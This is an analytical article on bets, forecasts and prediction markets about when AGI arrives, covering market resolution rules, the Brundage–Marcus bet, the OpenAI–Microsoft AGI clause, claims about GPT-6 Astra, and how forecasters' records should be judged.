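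This is a fair point about creators with a reputation to protect, such as dreev, who writes a newsletter called *AGI Friday*. But it applies less well to close decisions, where an honest person may not notice their own bias. Dreev promised to discuss objections and "outsource the final decision if needed", but admitted that traders have to trust him to judge when that is needed. He could largely have solved this problem by naming an outside judge in advance. One trader sold a position because judgment calls would remain even with good criteria.

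### What traders expect

The market on AGI arriving before 2026 stood at 1.1% on 1 November 2025. It almost certainly resolved No, because in February 2026 traders gave only a 5% chance of AGI arriving before 2027, which would include any arrival before 2026.

The most recent saved prices for the next four deadlines come from Manifold and from three other markets in the series: Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* and Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2030?*

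| AGI before | Chance | Date of price |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 9 May 2026 |
| 2028 | 15% | 9 May 2026 |
| 2029 | 29% | 18 April 2026 |
| 2030 | 61% | 9 April 2025 |

The differences between these prices imply that traders in spring 2026 saw about a 12% chance of AGI arriving during 2027 and about a 14% chance of it arriving during 2028.

The price for 2030 is a year older than the others and was probably out of date by the time of the others. For 61% to still be right, traders would have had to put 32% on 2029 alone, more than twice what they put on 2028. All four prices also predate the mathematical results of autumn 2026, so current prices could be quite different.

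These prices partly reflect how traders expect the resolver to behave. When someone asked on Manifold why the 2027 market had fallen, one answer was that excitement about OpenAI's o3 model had faded. Another was that traders had realized RemNi was gone and that moderators would be "predictably more conservative".

Traders may also bet No because they doubt they could use the winnings from a Yes bet. In the same discussion, a trader argued that No was the only reasonable bet because catastrophe would soon follow AGI and make mana worthless. Someone who believes this would bet No even if the market price understated the chance of AGI. Another trader replied that people would be fine for quite some time after AGI, so this reasoning probably affects only some of the trading.

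### The countdown to AGI

"AGI When?", the market behind Manifold's countdown, resolves to the year in which an AI exists that can pass a Turing test like Barnett's or the one in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. In 2024, a note said that the criteria were still a draft and might change. The note was still there in March 2026, by which time people had traded about 1.1 million mana.

The question is whether an AI could pass the test, so arguably no one has to hold it. But the text includes no rule for deciding the answer if no one does.

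Traders buy shares in individual years. The last option, 2049, also covers every later year and the possibility that AGI never arrives. One trader asked whether the 2049 shares cover later years. The trader dreev, who had bet on everything after 2025, replied that he hadn't thought of this and was now nervous about losing everything if the answer turned out to be 2051 or later. Another trader confirmed that they do.

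The displayed year has moved a lot:

| Date | Displayed year | Mana traded so far |
|---|---|---|
| About autumn 2024 | 2032 | 650,000 |
| 8 April 2025 | 2031 | 970,000 |
| 18 May 2025 | 2034 | 980,000 |
| Probably between May 2025 and February 2026 | 2046 | 1.1 million |
| 7 March 2026 | 2036 and 2038 | 1.1 million |

The 2046 figure probably predates March 2026, although it comes from a copy saved on 9 May 2026. That copy lacks comments from early 2026 that were already on Manifold in March, so the year had probably jumped to 2046 and come most of the way back before then.

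This is partly because the displayed year is a mean, although the description says the market is meant to find the community's median prediction. A Manifold trader noticed that the page displayed 2031 when the prices for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which put the median at 2029 or earlier. The final year, 2049, has a particularly strong effect on the mean. If traders put 60% on years that average 2028 and 40% on 2049, the page displays 2036, even though they think AGI will probably arrive much sooner.

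The market displays a mean, which people who quote it can mistake for a median. The Information reported that Manifold traders thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. If the 2036 came from this market's display, the report made that mistake.

But the mean can't explain 2046. The mean is as late as it can be for a given median if half the probability is on the median year and the other half is on 2049. For the mean to be 2046, the median has to be at least 2043, since

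0.5 × 2043 + 0.5 × 2049 = 2046

(With rounding, it could be 2042.) So if the display was correct, the median really had moved to the 2040s.

Thin trading is a better explanation of that jump. If the other years averaged 2033, traders would have had to put about 81% on "2049 or later" to move the display to 2046. It's unlikely that so many people became that pessimistic and then changed their minds. One large purchase or a fault in the display seems more likely.

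Smaller changes also point to thin trading. Between 8 April and 18 May 2025, the year moved from 2031 to 2034, while the total traded rose by only about 10,000 mana, ten times what a new user gets for free. The two copies saved on 7 March 2026 have the same comments and the same rounded volume, but one shows 2036 and the other 2038. Around autumn 2024, a trader warned on Manifold that one person could move the year significantly if nobody was ready to trade against them. At the time, 2043 cost three times as much as 2042 or 2044, which makes little sense as a forecast.

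The remaining explanation is that traders doubted anyone would hold the test. One trader sold shares in early 2026 partly for this reason. This doubt may account for some of the move from 2031 to the later 2030s. The passage of time explains less, because even if traders had put 10% on 2025, ruling out that year would have moved a mean of 2031 by only about eight months.

However, Metaculus forecasters had the same reasons for doubt, and in October 2025 their median for Barnett's version was still May 2029. His question requires somebody to hold the test and publish the result, so doubts about whether that will happen should matter more on Metaculus than on Manifold. Thin trading and the difference between a median and a mean probably explain more of the gap between the two sites than these doubts do.

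### Leaving the decision to someone else

Some market creators avoid judging for themselves whether AGI has arrived. One Manifold market copies the criteria of Metaculus question 5121, which include assembling a model car. In April 2026 it displayed a mean of 2036.38 from 23 traders, too few to justify two decimal places.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, lets Leopold Aschenbrenner decide how Manifold's *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* resolves. If Aschenbrenner doesn't say whether it happened, Mowshowitz will use his own judgment. Aschenbrenner presumably knows better than anyone what he meant, but he also made the prediction and has some incentive to confirm it. Asked how much this mattered, one trader said their forecast would fall from about 60% to about 50% if Mowshowitz were the judge. The market stood at 61% in December 2024.

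Another market, *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI*, leaves the decision to Manifold's users. Its creator planned to poll them at the start of each year on whether AGI had existed in the previous year. The market resolves to the first year for which more than half the respondents say Yes. The creator wanted to find out what people will eventually mean by "AGI" instead of choosing a definition.

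The market therefore measures how people who answer Manifold polls use the term "AGI". Their answers depend on both what AI can do and how demanding their standards are, and the poll doesn't separate the two. They might start calling a system AGI long before any AI has passed a two-hour Turing test or built a model car. They might also become more demanding as AI improves, so the majority could keep answering No while AI takes over more and more office work.

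Respondents can also hold shares in the market, which gives them a reason to vote for the answer they bet on. The creator promised to exclude results distorted by bots or manipulation, but a trader who votes once for a profitable answer would be hard to detect.

The market also depends on someone running the poll each year. When the poll about 2024 was due, the creator was taking a break from the site, and another user offered to run it. By 19 April 2026, only six people had traded, with a total of 533 mana. They gave 2026 a 9% chance and each year from 2027 to 2035 between 6% and 10%, which is close to having no opinion about the date.

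## Could one AI system count as AGI under one rule and fail another?

Yes, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may already be an example. When OpenAI released it in September 2026, the company's president said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. That statement might satisfy a rule based on OpenAI's announcements, but Astra would fail the Metaculus question that requires an AI to build a model car.

### The claims that AGI is already here

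The most carefully argued claim came in February 2026, in a *Nature* essay by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) answers yes. It argues that today's systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" once people clear up some confusions and stop favoring humans in the comparison. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes this passage.

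An extract in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* lists as evidence that GPT-4.5 was judged human 73% of the time in a Turing test, that AI earned gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, and that readers preferred AI's literary texts to those of human experts. The Turing test result is weaker than it sounds because the chats lasted only five minutes. But it is reasonable to ask that AI not be held to a higher standard than people, since nobody is good at everything.

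According to Johnson's report for UC San Diego, the essay also attributes some of the resistance to fear of what intelligent machines would do to society. That may be true of some critics, but it doesn't show they are wrong.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that Chen's group had changed the definition. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that people have recently weakened this to good scores on many benchmarks. They also argue that a machine can give the same answers as a person for different reasons. In one experiment, people and language models often agreed when they rated the reliability of news sources. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models answered confidently.

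None of the bets or forecasting questions depends on how an AI reaches its answers, so an AI that imitates intelligence perfectly would meet all their criteria. Overconfidence is different because it affects what the AI does, and an employer would notice it. The reply's economic evidence is less convincing. It is a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, which can't show what AI can already do.

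Jensen Huang, CEO of the chip company Nvidia, has said twice this year that AGI has arrived. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth over $1 billion. Huang answered, "I think it's now" (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*). He added that Fridman "didn't say forever", and seemed to be thinking of an app that makes a fortune and is forgotten within months. He put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

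Huang made his second declaration when Astra came out. Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to BusinessToday's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Marcus also said that Astra met only one or two points of a ten-point definition. If he meant the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, that is slightly more than the "approximately zero" he had counted on 2 September.

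OpenAI's position is harder to pin down. Its president, Greg Brockman, told an interviewer in the spring that he was "70 to 80% there", as R&D World reported. At Astra's launch he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He later wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", which is too vague to be proved wrong. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" days before the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

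Astra scored up to 99.9% on the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle games, but the foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the games are closed and deterministic, so they leave out much of what makes the real world difficult.

None of these claims appears to have settled a bet or a forecasting question. The Brundage–Marcus bet depends on a panel's verdict, and the Metaculus questions depend on test results or a committee's vote. In May, after the *Nature* essay and Huang's first declaration, Manifold traders put the chance of AGI before 2027 at 3%. The claims could directly settle only markets on what a company will announce.

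### Betting on an announcement

The real-money site Kalshi has a market that resolves Yes "If OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI by Dec 31, 2029", with OpenAI itself as the source for the outcome. In about April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a trading page for the market, showed a 15% chance of such an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

A second Kalshi market covers every company and has a stricter rule. The announcement "must explicitly state that the company has achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI, and phrases like "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" don't count. In June, Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* showed a 64% chance before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. Oddly, traders gave 2029 a 7% chance and 2030 only 2%. They may expect an announcement soon or not at all, or few people may trade the later deadlines.

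Polymarket runs a yearly market on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI. The 2025 market would have resolved Yes if the company or an official representative announced "that it has created an artificial general intelligence". Resolution relied mainly on information from OpenAI, but "a consensus of credible reporting" could also count. According to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*, about 1,000 traders exchanged $358,000, and late trades priced Yes at a tenth of a cent. The 2026 market was smaller, with about $78,000 traded and Yes at 12% in early June, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*

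If the 2026 edition uses the same rule, someone holding Yes shares could argue that Brockman had already settled the question. As OpenAI's president, he is surely an official representative, and he said he believed the company had reached AGI. Some news reports agreed, and Constantin (2026) put the claim in the headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

Someone holding No shares has the better argument. Brockman gave a personal belief and said only that AGI "might be about this model". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim in its launch materials. The market was apparently still open on 7 September, four days after the launch, because the headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still referred to what bettors expected OpenAI to announce.

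The case for Yes is even weaker on Kalshi. Brockman ended his briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", which isn't an explicit statement that OpenAI has achieved anything. Huang's "we've achieved AGI" doesn't seem to count either, since by "we" he apparently meant the industry, not Nvidia.

Kalshi's staff can interpret market rules very literally. In a market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars, they used the first figure *The New York Times* published and kept to it when the paper reported a higher one the next day, according to *Mantic Monday*. So if a company announced AGI and withdrew the claim a day later, a Kalshi market on AGI might still resolve Yes.

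These markets also let people bet on outcomes they already know or can change. The same column describes how Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an investor call by reciting five words that people in a market of about $50,000 had bet he would say. Nobody would declare AGI to win money in a $78,000 market, but an employee who had seen a draft of the announcement could easily profit.

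### What OpenAI and Microsoft agreed

For several years, an announcement of AGI would have had much larger consequences under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the terms changed.

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies needed a test for this. According to documents The Information reported on in December 2024, they had agreed that OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum its earliest investors were entitled to.

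This is much more definite than the definition in OpenAI's Charter, but it measures earnings rather than what the AI can do. A company could earn $100 billion from a chatbot that shows advertisements. It could also build an AI that does any office job and earn much less, because competitors with similar systems would force prices down.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any AGI declaration by OpenAI. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the panel's decision would change how the companies shared technology and revenue. Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel confirmed AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. Either way, it would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.

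The panel mattered because the two companies wanted opposite answers. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* argues that OpenAI had an obvious incentive to announce AGI as soon as possible and regain control of its technology, while Microsoft had an incentive to slow the process. Under the earlier terms, traders betting on an announcement were partly betting on a contract negotiation.

In February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they agreed that Microsoft's license would be non-exclusive and run through 2032, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both take this to mean the AGI clause is no longer in effect. If they are right, Brockman's remarks in September had no effect on the contract, and he could speak more freely than a year earlier.

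Companies still have other commercial reasons to claim AGI, because the claim attracts customers, investors and staff. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that Huang benefits too. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of these chips, so every company that wants to match Astra is a potential customer.

Companies also have reasons to hold back from declaring AGI. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI published an essay on 30 November arguing that companies should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass successive capability thresholds. A company that had just declared AGI would face awkward questions about its safeguards. OpenAI says that pausing the training of its most capable models in September hurt its competitive position, and a formal announcement could bring pressure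 for more pauses.

OpenAI may also never announce AGI because it has moved on to larger claims. A day after the essay, Altman said the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). If companies start announcing superintelligence instead, Kalshi's staff will have to decide whether that counts as announcing AGI. It might not count under a rule that requires the company to claim AGI explicitly.

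### Putting Astra through six rules

Astra is a good model for comparing the rules because its public record is unusually full. It may not have been the most capable model even at its release, when Anthropic's Fable 5.1 still ranked first on a widely used index, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. But the two were close, and a slightly better model would probably get the same verdicts.

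| Rule | Likely verdict on Astra | Missing evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of the ten tasks | Fails | Prize-level books, screenplays or discoveries | A panel that Marcus and Brundage must agree on |
| Metaculus' fixed tests | Might pass the weaker question; fails the harder one | An informed Turing test and a run of *Montezuma's Revenge*; a robot that builds the car | Metaculus' staff, or a question's author and two experts |
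| Two-hour Turing test | Probably fails as released | Any long test with expert judges | The test's judges, then Metaculus' staff or the bet's committee |
| Drop-in remote worker | Probably fails | Weeks of unsupervised work in real jobs | The Manifold user dreev |
| 15% growth in US output per person | Fails so far | Growth figures for 2027 and later | The US statistics agency, through its published figures |
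| Company announcement | Arguable on Polymarket; probably fails on Kalshi | A formal statement from OpenAI | Holders of the UMA currency, or Kalshi's staff |

A very generous panel could credit AI as a whole with eight of the ten tasks, but only by counting mathematical discoveries made by an unreleased OpenAI model other than Astra. Astra's known contribution to mathematics is smaller. It helped improve a result on gaps between prime numbers. Without the discovery task, Astra could get at most seven, even if the panel ruled in its favor on every other doubtful task. The bet allows several systems, so Brundage could still win with help from other models.

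Astra might well satisfy the older Metaculus question, which requires passing four tests, including an Atari game. Tom's Hardware reports that Astra can finish the 3D puzzle game *Portal* in a few hours. Astra cannot satisfy the harder question until someone connects it to a robot and it assembles the car.

The Turing test verdict is the least certain because nobody has run the test, but expert judges could probably recognize Astra by its chatbot habits.

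There are at least some relevant scores for the remote worker. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well an AI operates a computer, Astra succeeded on 72.6% of tasks and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows.

An employee's tasks often depend on each other. If a job consisted of five tasks like those in OSWorld, and Astra had an independent 72.6% chance on each, it would finish the whole job only 20% of the time:

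0.726⁵ ≈ 0.20

Astra could do better by noticing and repairing its mistakes, and human workers also fail some of these tasks. A trial in which managers gave Astra and newly hired people the same work for a month would be much more informative than another benchmark. On current evidence, though, it's hard to believe employers would generally prefer Astra to a competent person.

No model could pass the growth rule within a few months of its release. The first full quarter with Astra on sale ends in December 2026, and the government won't publish an estimate for it until about the end of January. Interest rates should react sooner. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that, according to economists, explosive growth should show up in real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save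 and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. A standard textbook formula is

real interest rate = impatience + *θ* × expected growth of consumption

where *θ* measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a poor present and a rich future. With impatience at 1% a year and *θ* at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, while expected growth of 15% gives 16%. A rise even a fraction of that size would be hard to miss, and investors barely responded to Huang's declaration.

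This suggests that investors don't expect the kind of boom that would win MacAskill's side the growth bet. It is weaker evidence about Astra's abilities, because investors could be wrong, or they could think that an AI as capable as a person would take years to change the economy.

### Precise rules and loose ones

The precise rules in this comparison are easy to check, but Astra can pass or fail them for reasons that have little to do with how general it is. If a robot arm dropped a small part, the harder Metaculus question would stay open. Kalshi's announcement rule is very precise, but it is the least connected to what the AI can do. The market would settle if a press officer wrote "we have achieved AGI" instead of "the AGI era", even if the model hadn't changed.

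The drop-in worker rule is loose, and it is much closer to what people mean by AGI. An AI can't pass it with one lucky demonstration or a well-chosen phrase, and dreev can ignore technicalities that would bind Metaculus' staff. But he has to decide what employers would generally prefer, and another reasonable person could disagree. Chen and Marcus, for example, might well reach opposite verdicts on the same AI under this rule.

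A panel that works from a detailed list of tasks, such as the one Marcus and Brundage plan, combines the two approaches, but it can't replace a task on the list that turns out to measure the wrong thing.

### Why different probabilities can both be right

In late 2025 The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the next year, and that Manifold's traders thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. These forecasts were about different events, so they don't show that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, who bet real money, were more optimistic. Manifold's traders were forecasting when an AI could pass a long Turing test, and OpenAI could announce AGI in 2026 even if no AI could pass that test until 2036.

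The next table shows this more clearly by comparing prices for the same deadline in the Kalshi markets and in RemNi's Manifold series, where moderators decide whether AGI exists.

| Deadline | Announcement (Kalshi) | AGI exists (Manifold) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15%, OpenAI only | 3% | 12 points |
| Before 2028 | 26%, OpenAI only | 15% | 11 points |
| Before 2029 | 64%, any company | 29% | 35 points |
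| Before 2030 | 44%, OpenAI only | 61% | −17 points |

If the two columns described one event, at least one of them would have to be badly wrong. Since they describe different events, the difference has a meaning of its own:

chance of an announcement without AGI ≥ chance of an announcement − chance of AGI

For 2029, this gives 64% − 29% = 35%. Someone who trusts both markets must see at least a 35% chance that a company will announce AGI before 2029 and that Manifold's moderators won't agree. That doesn't seem unreasonable after Huang's and Brockman's statements. In the last row the difference is negative, so the same person must see at least a 17% chance that AGI will exist before 2030 without an announcement from OpenAI, perhaps because another company builds it first.

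These figures are rough because Manifold's price for 2030 dates from April 2025 and the others from spring 2026, and because people trade less carefully with play money. Still, averaging the columns would make them less useful, since the result wouldn't be the probability of any one event.

Two market prices can conflict when one event includes the other. An announcement by OpenAI is also an announcement by a company, so the any-company market should never be cheaper than the OpenAI market for the same deadline, apart from small differences in their rules. For 2030, the any-company market was at 71% and the OpenAI market at 44%, which is consistent. If the prices were reversed, a trader could buy Yes in the any-company market and No in the OpenAI market, and make money whether or not OpenAI made an announcement.

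## What does each side stand to lose, and when?

Short-timeline forecasters have the most to lose on 31 December 2027, because more of their bets and claims expire then than on any other day before 2030. Skeptics have no comparable date, because they lose whenever an AI does what they said it wouldn't. They usually win only by waiting. Most bettors are risking fairly small sums, so the larger risk for them is that people will take them less seriously if they lose.

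### The calendar

The table lists the main bets and claims with deadlines by the end of 2030. Most of the claims without a stake come from Taylor's round-up.

| Deadline | Bet or claim | Who fails if it doesn't happen | Who fails if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Superintelligence "for sure" | Elon Musk | Nobody named |
| End of 2026 | AI probably better than people at any job done on a screen | Emad Mostaque | Nobody named |
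| End of 2026 | Home robots become real products, not just demos | Nobody named | Gary Marcus |
| Early 2027 | AI that matches Nobel winners in most fields | Anthropic | Nobody named |
| End of 2027 | Eight of the ten tasks | Miles Brundage | Gary Marcus |
| End of 2027 | AI superhuman at everything digital | Elon Musk | Gary Marcus |
| End of 2027 | Drop-in remote workers (65% chance) | Richard Ren and Adam Khoja, slightly | Nobody named |
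| End of 2027 | US unemployment averaging above 8% that year | David Manheim | Vasco Grilo |
| End of 2027 | Human extinction | Greg Colbourn | Nobody left |
| End of 2028 | AGI (75% chance) | Andrew Critch | Nobody named |
| 20 January 2029 | AGI "probably" within this US president's term | Sam Altman | Nobody named |
| January 2029 | AI gets A's on five of six of Bryan Caplan's exams | Matthew Barnett | Bryan Caplan |
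| End of 2029 | A machine passes the Kurzweil–Kapor Turing test | Ray Kurzweil | Mitch Kapor |
| 1 January 2030 | Human extinction | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Greg Colbourn | Nobody left |
| End of 2030 | AI produces interesting mathematics, in Daniel Litt's opinion | Michael Druggan | The user ludwigABAP |

Druggan has almost certainly already won the $1,000 bet in the last row. Litt conceded in August that AI would write papers as good as the best human ones, so he would find it hard to rule in 2030 that AI has produced nothing interesting.

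Several rows have nobody on the skeptical side because skeptics seldom attach their names to a date. One exception is the forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, whose full title adds that AGI "will still not be imminent". Only the first claim can be proved wrong on a particular day, because people will still disagree on 1 January 2030 about what is imminent.

The calendar also leaves out the largest bet, a $300,000 wager on explosive growth that runs to the end of 2033. If every deadline in the table passes without AGI, MacAskill's side will still have nearly three years left to win.

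### Money and reputation

Brundage and Marcus will donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result of their bet decides only who chooses the charities and what people remember. Both men probably care more about their reputations than the money. Brundage works on AI policy, and his advice on how fast governments should act depends partly on how fast he thinks AI is improving. Marcus, who staked $2,000, is best known for arguing that language models won't lead to AGI, so a loss would count against the main claim of his public career.

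A missed forecast is much easier to forget when no bet is attached. In 2025 Brundage wrote that AI capabilities dangerous enough to cause an incident with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths seemed to be coming that year. Taylor graded this "likely false", and few people seem to have noticed. If Brundage loses his bet with Marcus, Marcus will have good reason to mention it in his newsletter.

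Money matters more to some bettors than to others. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* lists Andrew Ho's stake as $200,000, twenty times MacAskill's $10,000. MacAskill is a well-known philosopher, so the embarrassment of losing could easily hurt him more than the loss of his stake, while Ho would probably be hurt more by losing the money.

Anonymous traders, by contrast, have no public reputation to protect. A Manifold user who is wrong about AGI loses mana, the site's play money, and a trader who loses real money on Kalshi or Polymarket doesn't have to explain the mistake to anyone. This makes it easier for them to trade on what they believe, but it also means other people don't learn which traders to ignore.

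Forecasters have even less to lose when their predictions are combined into a community median. If Brundage wins, most of the 54 Metaculus forecasters who together gave him a 17% chance in January 2025 will get bad scores, but nobody will have to defend the 17% figure, since possibly none of them posted it. Journalists can keep quoting the site's later medians without mentioning that one.

### What one outcome can refute

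A short-timeline forecaster who misses a date can name a later one. A skeptic who says there will be no AGI before 2030 can be wrong only once, because AGI arriving before then would refute the claim for good. So the two sides would build up different records even if they were equally good at forecasting. Short-timeline forecasters accumulate small public misses, while skeptics look right every year unless AGI arrives.

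How much a miss should count depends on the probability the forecaster gave. If AGI doesn't arrive by 2027, someone who gave it a 25% chance gets a Brier score of 0.06, while someone who gave it 91% gets a much worse score of 0.83. Brundage never published 91% as his forecast, but he accepted a bet that breaks even only at that probability. A loss should therefore count against him far more than against a forecaster who merely thought AGI by 2027 was a serious possibility.

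Forecasters can also make themselves easier to judge by publishing many probabilities at once. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, list seven forecasts that come due by the end of 2027:

| By | AI can | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% |
| November 2026 | Beat most trained people at forecasting world events | 60% |
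| December 2026 | Spot illegal touches of a piece in videos of chess games | 40% |
| March 2027 | Do software tasks that take people eight hours, half the time | 90% |
| December 2027 | Make a good mid-budget video game alone | 75% |
| December 2027 | Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | 85% |
| December 2027 | Work as a drop-in remote worker | 65% |

The probabilities add up to 5, so Ren and Khoja expect five of the seven predictions to come true. If only the chess referee and remote worker predictions fail, Ren and Khoja will have done well, even though critics could truthfully say their most important prediction for 2027 was wrong. They will have been badly overconfident if only two come true.

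A forecast that gives a date but only a vague probability can't be scored. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, said there was a "reasonable chance" that the world was six months from a disaster that kills very large numbers of people or the overthrow of the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him and notes that fears of an overthrow in May 2027 are still an outlier. If that month is uneventful, people will call this a failed prediction. Christiano could fairly reply that he might have meant 10%, though his defense would be stronger if he had given that number at the time.

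### Moving the date

Musk's dates have moved several times:

- In 2022 he suggested that AGI would probably arrive by 2029, the claim that led Wadhwa and Marcus to challenge him.
- In 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus quotes him adding that AI's total computing power would probably exceed that of all humans within five years.
- In 2025 he said digital superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure".
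- In August 2026 he expected AI to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

His first date was the most cautious, and it hasn't failed yet. Since 2024, though, his dates have mostly stayed one to two years away. He has also changed the event he is predicting, from AGI to an AI smarter than any human at anything, and then to one that is superhuman at digital work. In November, less than six weeks before his "for sure" deadline, he announced that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. Because he grades his own predictions, he can meet any deadline by redefining the event or declaring that it has happened.

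Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, has also changed his dates. In April 2025, *AI 2027* gave 2028 as a rough median for an AI that could program better than a company's best engineers. Later that year he expected strong AGI in five to ten years, while his colleague Eli Lifland's settings for their model put superintelligence in July 2034. Mother Jones reports that Kokotajlo now thinks "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all".

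These revisions are much easier to defend than Musk's. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates before the old ones had expired, and published medians that others could compare. Kokotajlo has also moved his in both directions, as one would expect from someone who responds to evidence. A forecaster who always has to postpone should have started with a later date, because news should move a forecast in directions the forecaster can't predict. If the forecast is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030, for example, news should sometimes raise that figure and sometimes lower it.

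Revising a forecast can also hurt a forecaster's reputation. Kokotajlo's critics can now quote whichever of his dates turns out worst, and the year in the title of *AI 2027* will be easier to remember than its authors' median forecast, which was a year later. Brundage can revise his forecast too, but his bet still ends in 2027.

### Moving the standard

Marcus's written terms mostly don't support the charge that he makes the test harder each time an AI passes it. People who expect AGI soon often make this charge against skeptics, and against him in particular. Four of his five tasks from 2022 are still in the bet, although AI can probably now do two of them. Marcus and Brundage have published two amendments. The one on obituaries arguably raised the standard, but they labelled the one on mathematics a "softening". Marcus's 2022 definition of AGI already required reliability.

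Marcus's statements outside the bet are more open to the charge. His *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* reprints a passage he wrote in summer 2025. In it, he says that worries about AGI become relevant only if AI can outcompete human scientists and technologists, and that he saw no evidence of this except in menial work such as autocomplete for coding. AI's mathematical results in 2026 are plainly more than menial work. He has acknowledged the most famous of them, the Riemann proof, but says a mathematician guided it for months. This objection is consistent with his test of whether AI can outcompete scientists, as long as he accepts an unguided result of the same quality when one comes.

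He comes closest to an answer in the same passage, where he complains that other people have lowered the standard, so that AGI now means reasoning as well as "Joe Sixpack, drunk on a Saturday". The complaint has some merit, since a company that wants to announce AGI has an obvious reason to prefer an easy definition. But he could still have raised the standard himself, even if others lowered it.

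It is fairer to judge Marcus by whether he ever said that passing would be enough. A skeptic who says "AI can't even do X" hasn't promised to concede when it does X, because X may be only one of many things AGI requires. In the bet, however, Marcus agreed that completing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. If Brundage wins and Marcus then says that the tasks never showed much, it will be fair to accuse him of changing his standard.

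Skeptics who never write down a test can't fail one on a set date, but they can still build up a bad record. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of finding it implausible, at each generation of GPT since 2019, that AI would get more intelligent than it already was. Pinker had set no deadline, but his old posts stayed online while the models improved, which left him open to this criticism.

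### Why refuse a bet you expect to win?

A short-timeline forecaster can have good reasons to turn down a bet that looks profitable. If AGI kills everyone, nobody can collect. If it makes everyone rich, the winnings may not matter much. Suppose someone thinks AGI by 2030 is 60% likely and gets the offer of an even $1,000 bet, but expects a dollar to be worth only a quarter as much to them after AGI. In today's dollars, the bet is worth

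0.60 × $250 − 0.40 × $1,000 = −$250

Giving the winnings to charity doesn't necessarily help. If MacAskill wins the growth bet, Moll's $40,000 will go to work on AI safety and related risks after the explosion in growth has begun, when it may be too late to do much good. (Money could also be worth more after AGI, for instance if investments suddenly earn enormous returns, so this argument depends on what the bettor expects.)

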